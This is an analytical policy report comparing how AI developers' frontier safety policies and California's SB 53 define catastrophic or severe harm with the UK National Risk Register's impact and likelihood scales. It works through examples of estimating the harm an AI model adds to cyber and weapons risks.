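| OpenAI's voluntary policy, money | $200 billion (£154 billion) | 5 (catastrophic) | about 15 times the level's starting point |

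The exchange rate hardly affects the result, because a billion dollars stays in level 3 as long as a pound is worth more than a dollar.

An event with 51 victims, just enough to be catastrophic in California, is therefore "moderate" (level 3) in Britain if everyone affected dies and "limited" (level 2) if they all survive with serious injuries. A mix of deaths and serious injuries usually scores level 2 as well. For example, 25 deaths and 26 serious injuries each fall in level 2. The death toll reaches level 3 only if at least 41 of the 51 victims die.

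The level 2 result for injuries is probably a little too low, because the British definition of casualties includes minor injuries, illness and harm to mental health. An explosion that seriously injures 51 people would probably leave dozens more with cuts or shock, and 81 casualties are enough for level 3.

Past cyber attacks, whether or not they involved AI, give a sense of scale for the monetary thresholds. The 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op cost up to £440 million (about $570 million), which is below both California's threshold and the one in OpenAI's voluntary policy. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), which is above California's threshold but little more than 1% of OpenAI's.

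Even the Jaguar Land Rover attack might not count under the Californian definition, which OpenAI's summary describes as covering "property damages or losses". The attack stopped a factory, and if "property" applies to both "damages" and "losses", lost production may not qualify. That could exclude much of the £1.9 billion cost. British assessors could count the lost production because their economic dimension includes lost working hours.

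The single-incident requirement causes a problem similar to the one with the DHS minimum for cyber attacks on data. If a criminal group spread a billion dollars of losses over 5,000 firms, a lawyer could argue that these were 5,000 separate incidents.

Level 5, the top of the British scale, covers many disasters that OpenAI's voluntary definition excludes. An attack that cost £50 billion and injured nobody would rate as catastrophic on the British scale, but its cost would be a third of OpenAI's minimum. An attack that killed 1,100 people would also reach level 5, but it would meet OpenAI's definition only if it gravely injured hundreds more.

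The AI thresholds also equate a death with a larger financial loss than the British bands do. California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion imply $20 million per death, or about £15 million. OpenAI's voluntary figures imply about $100 million, or £77 million. The highest value implied at any edge of the British bands is £10 million. Nobody seems to have chosen these rates on purpose, but they make it harder for financial crime to qualify as severe. A £9 billion wave of fraud would reach British level 4, but it is less than 6% of the loss that OpenAI's voluntary definition requires.

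### Why a law can set a lower line

A legal trigger and a planning category have different consequences, so they need not start at the same number. When the British government grades a scenario 5, it tells hospitals, councils and power companies to prepare for a national disaster. If it gave that grade to every attack that might kill 51 people, the grade would not help in deciding what to prepare for first. California's figures determine which dangers a developer must assess, reduce and describe publicly. Those duties cost much less than stockpiling vaccines or building flood defences, so lawmakers can reasonably apply them to events that a national government would cope with.

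The duties also apply earlier. Emergency planners mainly reduce the harm from an event already happening, while a developer can withhold a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. A model that can help one group kill 60 people can also help other groups do the same, and ten such attacks would kill 600. Each attack on its own is only level 3, but a single event with 600 deaths would be level 4.

Crossing OpenAI's threshold doesn't automatically stop a model's release, which makes a low threshold easier to defend. The company weighs the scale and probability of the harm against its safeguards, and withholds a model only if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. It could therefore accept a remote chance of 51 deaths, but presumably not a strong one.

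The label is a better target for criticism than the number. Someone who reads about "catastrophic risk" in a document written to satisfy California's law may imagine a pandemic. Yet London's scenario for a rail accident, with up to 30 deaths and 100 casualties, would reach the Californian total if 21 of those casualties were serious. (A rail accident would of course also have to involve an AI model for the Act to apply.)

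California's threshold is lower than the British one for only some kinds of event, because it doesn't measure lost services. The hypothetical attack that cuts off water to 400,000 people could reach level 5 if officials graded it by its worst consequence. But it kills only six people and costs about $520 million, so it would meet California's definition only if at least 45 of the 60 illnesses counted as serious injuries. California's figures would suit a bombing or a chemical release much better than an attack on infrastructure.

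### Severe, significant and catastrophic without amounts

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two degrees of harm, "significant" and "severe", and gives no figure for either. The lower degree was new in this version, released in April. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the lower level if it creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. It reaches the higher level if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

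The boundary matters because Google DeepMind requires more at the higher level. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both levels, but at the higher one it also requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to scrutiny, that the risk is acceptable. A model that could help an attacker kill 300 people would need a safety case if "severe" starts at California's 51 deaths, but not if it starts at OpenAI's thousands. Britain's definition of "significant" as 201 to 1,000 deaths doesn't settle the question, because Google DeepMind may have meant something quite different by the word.

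The company has no lower level for cyber attacks, although it may add one as its threat models develop. An attack as large as the one on Jaguar Land Rover must therefore either count as severe or fall below every cyber level in the framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses "catastrophic" in what the company calls its plain meaning, and gives as examples "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids the definitions in laws such as SB 53 and handles those laws' requirements in separate documents. The policy's examples are far more severe than the minimum for level 5 on the British scale, since a bomb that killed 1,500 people would count as catastrophic in the British register without destabilising the world.

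Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, calls the lower one CB-1. It applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but the threshold doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

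ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* uses the label CB-2 for the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic uses Covid-19 as the reference point for this threshold, so the weapons must be able to cause comparable or worse consequences.

Covid-19 is associated with more than 200,000 British deaths, so this threshold is also well inside level 5. A new pathogen that killed 20,000 people in Britain would easily meet OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm but would cause only a tenth of the deaths from Covid-19. A threshold based on a past event has the advantage of covering closed schools, overwhelmed hospitals and economic losses as well as deaths. But it doesn't specify how close a "comparable" event has to be. It also works better for biological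 threats than for chemical ones, because it is hard to see how a chemical weapon, which doesn't spread from person to person, could cause harm on that scale.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from a list of outcomes that the company wants to prevent. To qualify, an outcome has to pass four tests:

- Meta can identify a plausible route to it and simulate at least one scenario along that route.
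- Its effects are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, without general-purpose AI.
- Its effects are felt immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put them right.

For cyber attacks, the harm Meta describes is "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Those two outcomes could be several levels apart on the British scale. In one of Meta's scenarios, attackers hold a company's systems to ransom or steal its most important intellectual property, which might cost tens of millions of pounds (level 2) or several billion (level 4). Another outcome is mass fraud, extortion and scams, in which software finds victims, wins their trust and launders the money. Meta can count this kind of harm even if it consists of thousands of separate crimes, but California's single-incident rule might not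 allow this. Fraud is an odd fit for Meta's own tests, though, because losses build up gradually and banks can sometimes recover the money.

Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes also includes the spread of "medium-impact" chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The list doesn't give a casualty figure separating medium from high impact, so a reader can't tell whether a medium-impact weapon would kill 20 people or 2,000.

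### What developers measure instead

Developers test what a model can do because they can't observe how many people it will help to kill. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. In theory, the company first decides how much harm is severe, then works out what a model would have to do to cause it. Google DeepMind describes its higher levels this way, as the minimum abilities a model needs to follow the main foreseeable routes to severe harm.

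The wording often no longer mentions harm by the end of this process. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This description is useful to a tester, but it includes no victims or losses, so "Critical" is not a forecast that Astra will cause thousands of deaths and can't be matched with a British impact level.

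The top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework is almost the same as the Critical level in its voluntary policy, although the framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths and the policy as thousands. The overlap may be reasonable, since a model that can break into many hardened systems unaided could plausibly help cause either number of deaths. But it suggests that these figures have little influence on where OpenAI sets its capability thresholds.

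Meta's recent testing shows that a company can reach a decision about a model without putting a figure on the harm. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta concludes that it can't rule out that the model, before safeguards, could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome in both chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity. Meta's policy allows a model at that level to be deployed only with safeguards that the company has tested. Because Meta hasn't stated how much harm counts as catastrophic, outsiders can question the quality of the tests but can't check whether the outcome would be severe enough to qualify.

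The numbers the companies do give mostly describe the attacker or the work involved. Anthropic imagines a weapons programme with millions of dollars and access to only a few hundred suitable specialists in the world. One of Meta's cyber scenarios involves flaws that a team of human experts would take a month or more to find. These figures help an evaluator choose a test, but they don't show how much the attack would harm its victims.

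The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons measures a novice's advantage over someone with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore agree that an attack would kill 500 people and still disagree about whether a model had contributed enough to reach a threshold.

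### The case for a number

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that other people can check them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the policy, welcomes the new lower level but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. With a numerical threshold, a critic who thought an attack could kill 2,000 people, when the company expected 20, would at least know that the disagreement affected the result. The company would still have to use its judgement to estimate the harm.

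Numbers also make changes to a threshold visible. When OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people, readers could see that an attack with 300 victims, which might well have counted before, no longer would. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A change in wording like this is much harder to place on a scale, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

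Finally, figures allow comparisons between companies. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments. Those third parties would struggle to treat companies equally if each company could define "severe" for itself.

### The case against

The strongest objection to a numerical threshold is that nobody can predict the harm precisely enough to apply it. The experts who advised DHS, for example, couldn't agree on the harm from a cyber attack. An analyst who thinks an attack would kill between 10 and 1,000 people can't say whether it would kill more than 50. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could choose an estimate of 45, and a regulator would have little evidence to challenge it. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing.

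Figures for deaths and money also leave out harms that people care about for other reasons. OpenAI's governance framework covers weapons, cyber attacks, the loss of human control over a model and the manipulation of elections, but the company doesn't yet estimate the severity of manipulation in the way it does for the other three. Much of the harm from a manipulated election would be to democratic institutions, and it can't sensibly be converted into a number of deaths.

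Meta makes a related argument about loss of control. It thinks many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, so it concentrates on failures it can identify now, such as losing the ability to monitor a model while it operates. That argument is reasonable for a system whose future behaviour is unknown, but less persuasive for ordinary misuse, where there are records of past frauds, ransomware attacks and chemical releases.

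Anthropic's policy suggests that developers are willing to use numbers when they have something to count. One of its thresholds concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If training resources and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. An 81-fold improvement in a single year would therefore be double the usual pace. Anthropic can compare that figure with its own training records, but it has no similar records of attacks that used its models to kill people.

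These objections are good reasons not to treat 50 deaths as a precise boundary, but they are weaker against treating it as an approximate one. An analyst who can't distinguish 45 deaths from 55 may still be able to distinguish dozens from tens of thousands, which is the difference between California's threshold and Anthropic's comparison with Covid-19. Outsiders need more than a published amount of harm, however. OpenAI has published two amounts, but its capability tiers don't include estimates of the harm a model at each tier could cause, so nobody outside the company can check whether the tiers correspond to either amount.

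## Do worst-case scenarios and likelihood bands show what AI adds to a risk?

A precise harm threshold doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the developer's own model. National registers don't help much either, because they score a whole event regardless of the tools the attackers use. The British entry for a cyber attack on a water company has one impact score and one likelihood score, and neither separates attacks that depend on AI from those that don't.

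### The harm that a model adds

What a developer needs is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it:

added expected harm = the sum, over all severity levels, of (probability with the model − probability without it) × harm at that level.

Both probabilities cover the same period, and the harm is a typical figure for the severity level, in deaths or pounds. Anterola and colleagues use the same subtraction to estimate uplift, but they add up the differences by type of attack, whereas this version adds them up by severity.

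Suppose an attack on a water company would kill 150 people and has a 6% chance of happening in the next two years. A new AI model doubles that chance to 12%, which adds (12% − 6%) × 150 = 9 expected deaths. The attack's position on the British matrix wouldn't change. Both probabilities fall in the 5–25% band, so its likelihood score stays at 4, and its impact score stays the same because the attack would be no deadlier.

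A risk in that band can become almost five times as likely without leaving it. In the lowest band, which covers likelihoods under 0.2%, a risk's likelihood could rise from 0.001% to 0.19%, a factor of 190, and still score 1. Yet an increase from 4.9% to 5.1% would raise the score by a level while adding only 0.3 expected deaths in this example. Whether a risk moves on the matrix is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has provided uplift.

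Officials have a good reason for using wide bands, since they can rarely tell a 6% chance from a 12% one. But an analyst can sometimes know the ratio between two probabilities better than either probability. If a trial shows that attackers succeed twice as often with the model, the factor of two may be roughly right whether the original chance was 3% or 10%. For an attack that would kill 150 people, the added harm would then be between 4.5 and 15 expected deaths. That range is wide, but it is more informative than an unchanged score.

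Frequent attacks cause a different problem, because the likelihood score measures only the chance of at least one event and can hide an increase in their number. If attacks come independently at an average of 2.3 in two years, the chance of at least one is 90%. Doubling the average to 4.6 raises that chance to 99%, so subtracting the probabilities gives an increase of only nine percentage points. DHS avoided this problem by estimating how many times a year each event would happen. For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, the expected number of attacks should replace the probabilities in the formula.

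### When AI makes an attack bigger

AI could also make an attack more harmful without making it more likely. In this invented case, the attackers would have struck without AI, but the model helps their malware reach more treatment plants before engineers notice.

| Severity | Deaths assumed | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 100 | 8% | 6% | −2 |
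| Level 4 | 500 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 8 |
| Level 5 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 20 |
| Any of these | | 10% | 10% | 26 |

The chance of an attack stays at 10%, but expected deaths rise from 36 to 62. The first row is negative because some attacks that would have killed 100 people now kill more. Most of the added harm comes from the worst outcome, even though it remains very unlikely.

No score would change here either, because every row would stay in its likelihood band even if the register gave each one a separate entry. The result also depends heavily on the number of deaths an analyst assumes for level 5, which has no upper limit. With 50,000 deaths instead of 5,000, the model would add 206 expected deaths rather than 26. Publishing only the total hides that choice, so it is better to publish the whole table.

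### Intent, capability and vulnerability

The Cabinet Office says British assessors estimate the likelihood of a malicious act by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, but it doesn't give a formula.

AI evaluations, especially uplift trials, mainly provide evidence about capability. British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks used to rely on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models are becoming able to find software weaknesses and write the code to exploit them.

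Evaluations can only partly inform the judgement about vulnerability. A tester can run a model against copies of real networks and count how many it breaks into, but the danger also depends on how quickly the owners repair their systems. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers already need only days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and that AI could cut this to hours. A company that takes a week to install a repair would then be more exposed, even if nothing about the company had changed.

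AI can also make targets safer. The NCSC's Project DROMOS uses advanced models to look for flaws in government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A test of how well a model attacks would not measure this benefit.

Evaluations provide almost no evidence about intent. Trial organisers tell participants to attack, so the results can't show how many people outside the laboratory would want to. That is a question for intelligence agencies, and the answer affects which attackers' uplift matters. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting network in the year to May 2026, and believes that states were behind about three-quarters of them. States can afford specialists, so a trial showing a large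 benefit for novices reveals little about these attackers.

An example shows how a trial result differs from a likelihood. The original 6% could be a 30% chance that somebody tries multiplied by a 20% chance that they succeed. A trial might then find that the model raises the success rate to 40%.

- If every attacker uses the model, the chance of a successful attack rises to 12%.
- If only half of them do, the average success rate is 30% and the chance is 9%.
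- If easier attacks also tempt more people, so that the chance of an attempt doubles to 60%, the chance of a successful attack reaches 24%.

The trial result is the same each time, and all the answers still earn a likelihood score of 4.

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government says that AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to attempt them. Most of this concerns attackers' capability, though a lower barrier might also lead more people to try. The Cabinet Office mentioned the rapid spread of increasingly sophisticated AI when it announced the new entries for attacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems. Neither the guide nor the announcement estimates how much AI contributes to a score, so AI could account for much of the water attack's 5–25% likelihood or hardly any of it.

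Records of past attacks can at least help estimate how likely an attack would be without the model. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, argues that AI lets people find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale rather than giving them new ways to attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives figures from the NCSC's annual report that support him. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: through a publicly accessible application, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. If AI mostly speeds up old methods, records from before its arrival are a reasonable baseline. They would be much less useful if AI enabled a kind of attack nobody had tried.

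### One worst case or several?

Choosing the wrong scenario can do more damage than any error in the score. British officials had ranked an influenza pandemic among the country's gravest risks, but they expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths, as the chair of the committee on risk planning recalled in a debate in the House of Lords (2023). By then, Covid-19 had caused about 211,000.

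The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examined how the country had prepared. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, the inquiry found that planners relied too heavily on the single scenario of pandemic influenza and concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread. They also paid too little attention to how one failure leads to another. The inquiry recommended that the British governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

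The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee had already criticised the system in 2021 as "deficient and too inflexible", centralised and opaque, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee's remedy differed from the inquiry's. It wanted the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general readiness for whatever happens, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*.

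General readiness is attractive to a government because the next disaster may be one that nobody has listed. It is much less useful to an AI developer, who has to test a particular model for specific abilities. A developer would get more from the inquiry's advice to consider several scenarios, since each could be one row in the table of added harm.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* suggests how to build such a set of scenarios. The Cabinet Office asked the Academy in January 2021 to review the method behind the 2019 national assessment. In one of the paper's case studies, the operator of the British electricity system plans around four futures that differ in how fast the country cuts carbon emissions and how much society changes. An AI threat model could similarly vary how much the AI helps attackers and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Two levels of each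 would give four scenarios, which would be easier to discuss than one "worst plausible" attack and would show which assumption matters more.

The Academy also recommends basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood. This is sound advice for a hospital, which needs spare beds whether the chance of a disaster is 6% or 12%. But if an AI model's main effect were to raise that chance from 6% to 12%, a developer following the advice would give the increase too little weight.

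The UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords committee's report and accepted many of its recommendations. The Academy reports that officials also adopted many of its own proposals for the 2021–22 assessment. The UK Government (2025) says in its *Resilience Action Plan* that it now updates the national assessment several times a year and has eight standing panels of outside experts to challenge it.

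Most risks still have a single scenario. Only five of the 65 risk numbers in the 2026 matrix have lettered variants, although the government splits some other risks, such as chemical and biological attacks, by size. One practical reason to limit the number of scenarios is that each needs its own evidence and reviewers. A local planner with little time may also prefer one demanding scenario to five.

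Better scenarios alone wouldn't have been enough to fix the UK's response to Covid-19 in early 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population could catch the virus, with very heavy loss of life. They still did too little, and the inquiry calls February 2020 "a lost month".

A single worst-case scenario has a further drawback for AI risks because a new model can change what counts as plausible. Officials might assess an attack on one water company and exclude a simultaneous attack on ten because hardly anyone could coordinate it. If a model that could coordinate it then appeared, the risk's owner might replace the original scenario with the larger attack, which would have a higher impact but probably a lower likelihood. Anyone comparing the two editions of the register would see the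 likelihood fall even though AI had made every version of the attack easier. Keeping the original scenario alongside the new one would prevent this confusion.

### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Plotting scenarios on a matrix can mislead even when the scenarios are well chosen. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and that it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that the ratings are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, and that two people may grade the same uncertain harm differently.

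The British bands can produce the wrong order with quite ordinary numbers.

| | Chance in two years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score, on deaths alone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 24% | 190 | 4 | 3 | 45.6 |
| Attack B | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |

Attack A has more than three times as many expected deaths as attack B, but B looks worse because it has the same likelihood score and a higher impact score.

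The error also affects decisions about safeguards. Suppose the same money could halve the chance of either attack. Spending it on A would prevent 22.8 expected deaths, but the chance would fall only to 12%, so the likelihood score would stay at 4. Spending it on B would prevent 6.3 expected deaths, and the score would drop to 3. An official who judged safeguards by whether they moved a risk on the matrix would choose B.

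Cox concluded that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them, which is roughly what the British government tries to do. Both attacks in the table deserve a plan, so their order hardly matters for planning, but it matters a good deal to a developer with two threats to test and one team of evaluators.

### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers, unlike floods, may well switch targets when defences improve. DHS acknowledged in its 2011 assessment that it did not explicitly model how terrorists change their tactics in response to new defences. Horne similarly described cyber attacks as an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries" and not simply a risk to manage, according to Computer Weekly.

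This makes it easy to overestimate a safeguard. If a developer stops a model from helping with attacks on water companies, a test of that one task will show a large improvement. But attackers who turn to hospitals instead may do just as much harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends that planners writing scenarios use "red teaming", in which people play the adversary and look for what the defenders have overlooked. Evaluators could test safeguards the same way, by giving the red team a goal, such as disrupting any essential service in a city, and letting it choose the method.

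Attackers can also switch to another AI model, which complicates the "without" half of the formula. If the chance of an attack is 6% without any AI, 10% with the models already available, and 12% with a new one, the new model's developer can truthfully claim that it adds only two percentage points, because attackers who couldn't use it would use competing models. If several companies with similar models all reasoned this way, each might find that its own contribution was small, even though AI as a whole had doubled the chance of an attack.

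Both comparisons are legitimate. The two-point figure is relevant to whether one company should release one model, while the six-point figure is relevant to how much a government should spend on defending water companies, or whether it should regulate the whole industry. A threat model that reports only the smaller figure would mislead that government.

### Is two years the right window?

AI may be changing too fast for the two-year window that British assessors use for malicious risks. The government's AI Security Institute estimates that the cyber abilities of leading models now double about every four months, down from every eight months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. At that pace, they would increase 64-fold in two years, compared with eightfold at the earlier pace. These figures describe performance in tests, so they don't show that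 an attack would become 64 times as likely. But they do suggest that the models available at the start of the window are a poor guide to the tools attackers will have at the end.

A long window also makes sudden changes in risk look smaller. A steady risk of 0.25% a month comes to about 6% over two years. If a new model doubles the monthly risk halfway through, the two-year figure rises to about 9%. That figure is accurate, but it is only about 50% higher, even though the risk in the second year is twice that in the first.

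Shortening the window to six months would reduce the probability of the same steady risk to about 1.5%, which would lower its likelihood score from 4 to 3 even though the threat hasn't changed. A developer that used six-month windows couldn't compare its scores with the national ones unless it also rescaled the bands.

It seems better to keep the two-year period and reassess more often. The Academy recommends timing each review by how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society, and the government's regular updates are a step towards that. The release of a much more capable AI model would be an obvious time to reassess.

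Frequent reassessment needs a fixed baseline, though. Suppose four models appear in succession and each raises the chance of an attack by a fifth. The chance rises from 6% to about 12%, but an analyst who compares each model only with the previous one finds increases of about one to two percentage points. Also comparing each model with the original 6% would show that the chance had doubled.

A model can also keep doing harm after its developer has replaced it. The developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Criminals can keep using the old copy for years, and any hidden access they have gained to a network may last as long. For a downloadable model, the assessment should therefore cover at least the full two years, even if a successor appears sooner.

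## Which AI harms do the national scales merge or leave out?

Some AI harms would be hard to place on a national scale even if analysts knew exactly how much the AI had contributed. A disaster can be larger than anything the top level covers, or fall mostly on people in other countries. Harm can also consist of thousands of small crimes, or build up so slowly that it never becomes an emergency.

### Everything above 1,000 deaths

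In the pandemic scenario that the UK government published in 2023, half the population falls ill, 4% of the sick need hospital treatment and 2.5% die. About 1.34 million people would need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 would die, assuming that no action by people or governments slows the disease. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths, because level 5 has no upper limit.

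Adding levels is easy. If the upper limit for deaths keeps rising fivefold, level 5 ends at 5,000, level 6 at 25,000, and so on.

| Level | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | Covid-19 in Britain |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | the 2023 pandemic scenario |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | everyone in Britain |
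| 12 | 78–391 million | |
| 13 | 391 million–1.95 billion | |
| 14 | 1.95–9.8 billion | everyone alive |

Even this scale merges some very different outcomes. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for DHS, estimates that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. A war that killed 2 billion people would leave three-quarters of humanity alive, but it would be level 14, the same as human extinction. A scale based on deaths would need a separate note on whether anyone could recover.

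The extra levels are worth having only if they would change a decision. Levels 6 to 9 might do so for British emergency planners, because an epidemic that kills 5,000 people requires much less hospital space and mortuary capacity than one that kills 840,000. UKHSA already starts the top level of its scale at 5,001 deaths. But planners can find the 840,000 figure on the pandemic's page in the 2023 register, so they don't need the matrix for it. The upper end of level 11 wouldn't help them, because nobody in Britain would be left to carry out a plan.

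The higher levels could matter more for prevention. In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments and found few or no global catastrophes in them. The Norwegian government, for example, mentions in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss what that would do to the rest of the world. Boyd and Wilson want governments to include such events and rank risks by expected deaths instead of plotting them on a matrix. They argue that even if officials count only people alive today and look one year ahead, several threats to human survival appear to have a higher expected toll than the risks that national assessments usually include.

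The matrix can make one threat look much less urgent than another even when their expected deaths are roughly similar. Suppose the pandemic with 840,000 deaths has a 5% chance of happening in five years, the bottom of its likelihood band. That is an average of 8,400 deaths a year. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that another threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, including 67 million people in Britain. Its expected British toll is 6,700 deaths a year. On the matrix, the pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while the extinction threat scores 5 and 1. With the extra levels, their impact scores would be 9 and 11, and a reader could at least see why the less likely threat deserves attention.

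The weakest part of this calculation is the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 67 deaths a year, and nobody knows which figure is closer. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to over 80%. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. Estimates can change greatly even for hazards that scientists have studied for decades. Boyd and Wilson note that Swiss officials put the yearly chance of one kind of extreme solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020.

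Rankings by expected deaths also depend on choices that have nothing to do with evidence. Boyd and Wilson invented six risks and varied the scenario, the time horizon, the decision rule and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future death counts than one today. The order of the risks changed in seven of their eight analyses. They reasonably conclude that governments should debate these choices openly, but a debate wouldn't supply the missing probabilities.

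A government could examine a risk closely without claiming to know how likely it is. Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the British assessment didn't sufficiently explore severe risks with a low probability, or risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The submission to Parliament draws on twelve interviews with civil servants.

Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as human oversight of decisions in high-risk fields, the ability to withdraw a harmful system, and a pause in development until safety protocols are in place. They mark planning for response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible routes and outcomes are too uncertain. The highest levels would therefore be useful mainly to someone deciding whether to build or release a system. If a company already applies its strictest safeguards to any threat of 2,000 deaths, knowing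 that a threat is level 9 rather than level 5 helps only if the company would respond to level 9 with something stronger, such as not training the model.

### Victims in other countries

The British focus on domestic harm shows in the 2023 register, where a natural disaster that causes a humanitarian crisis overseas scored only 3 for impact. The scenario for an emerging infectious disease starts with an epidemic in another country, but the UK government gives figures only for the up to 2,000 cases that follow in Britain. Up to a quarter of those patients die. The maximum of 500 deaths falls in level 4, however many people die where the virus first appeared.

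This is reasonable for a register that helps British hospitals and councils prepare, since other governments plan for their own populations. But nobody can get a worldwide total by adding up the national assessments. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, Kevin Kohler's comparison of nine European countries for CSS, found notable differences in how likely and how harmful officials thought hazards such as pandemics and severe space weather would be. The countries face similar dangers from these hazards, so at least some of the differences probably come from the assessors.

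An AI developer usually offers one model in many countries at once. Suppose criminals use a model to attack hospitals in 40 countries, and 30 people die in each. If every country used the British bands, each would correctly record a "limited" event at level 2, but the combined 1,200 deaths would be a catastrophe at level 5. The developer should count all 1,200 deaths, because a safeguard in the model could have prevented any of them.

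Counting people worldwide raises the question of whether a death should carry the same weight in every country. Deaths could instead be graded as a share of each country's population. This table uses Britain's population of 67 million as the standard and compares two other countries, one with about as many people as Iceland and the other with about as many as India.

| Population | Deaths equal in share to 1,000 in Britain | British equivalent of 200 deaths | Level of 200 deaths by share |
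|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 6 | 33,500 | 5 |
| 67 million | 1,000 | 200 | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 21,000 | 10 | 2 |

By absolute count, 200 deaths are level 3 in all three countries. Deaths as a share of the population better reflect the strain on a society. A country of 400,000 people has few hospitals and probably couldn't treat the victims of such an attack without help from abroad. But using shares also makes each life count for less in a large country, where an attack that killed 20,000 people would not quite reach level 5. That would be hard to defend to the victims' families or to use as a reason for weaker safeguards.

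Shares are easier to justify for money, since a rich country can absorb a loss that would severely damage a poor one. According to Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission recommends that national assessments include any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, that threshold is £18 billion, level 5 on the British bands. In an economy of £30 billion, it is £180 million, level 3.

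Absolute numbers of deaths are the better measure for deciding whether to release a model because they can be added up across borders. A developer could also flag any attack that might overwhelm a small country, but a single level can't represent both that risk and the total number of people harmed.

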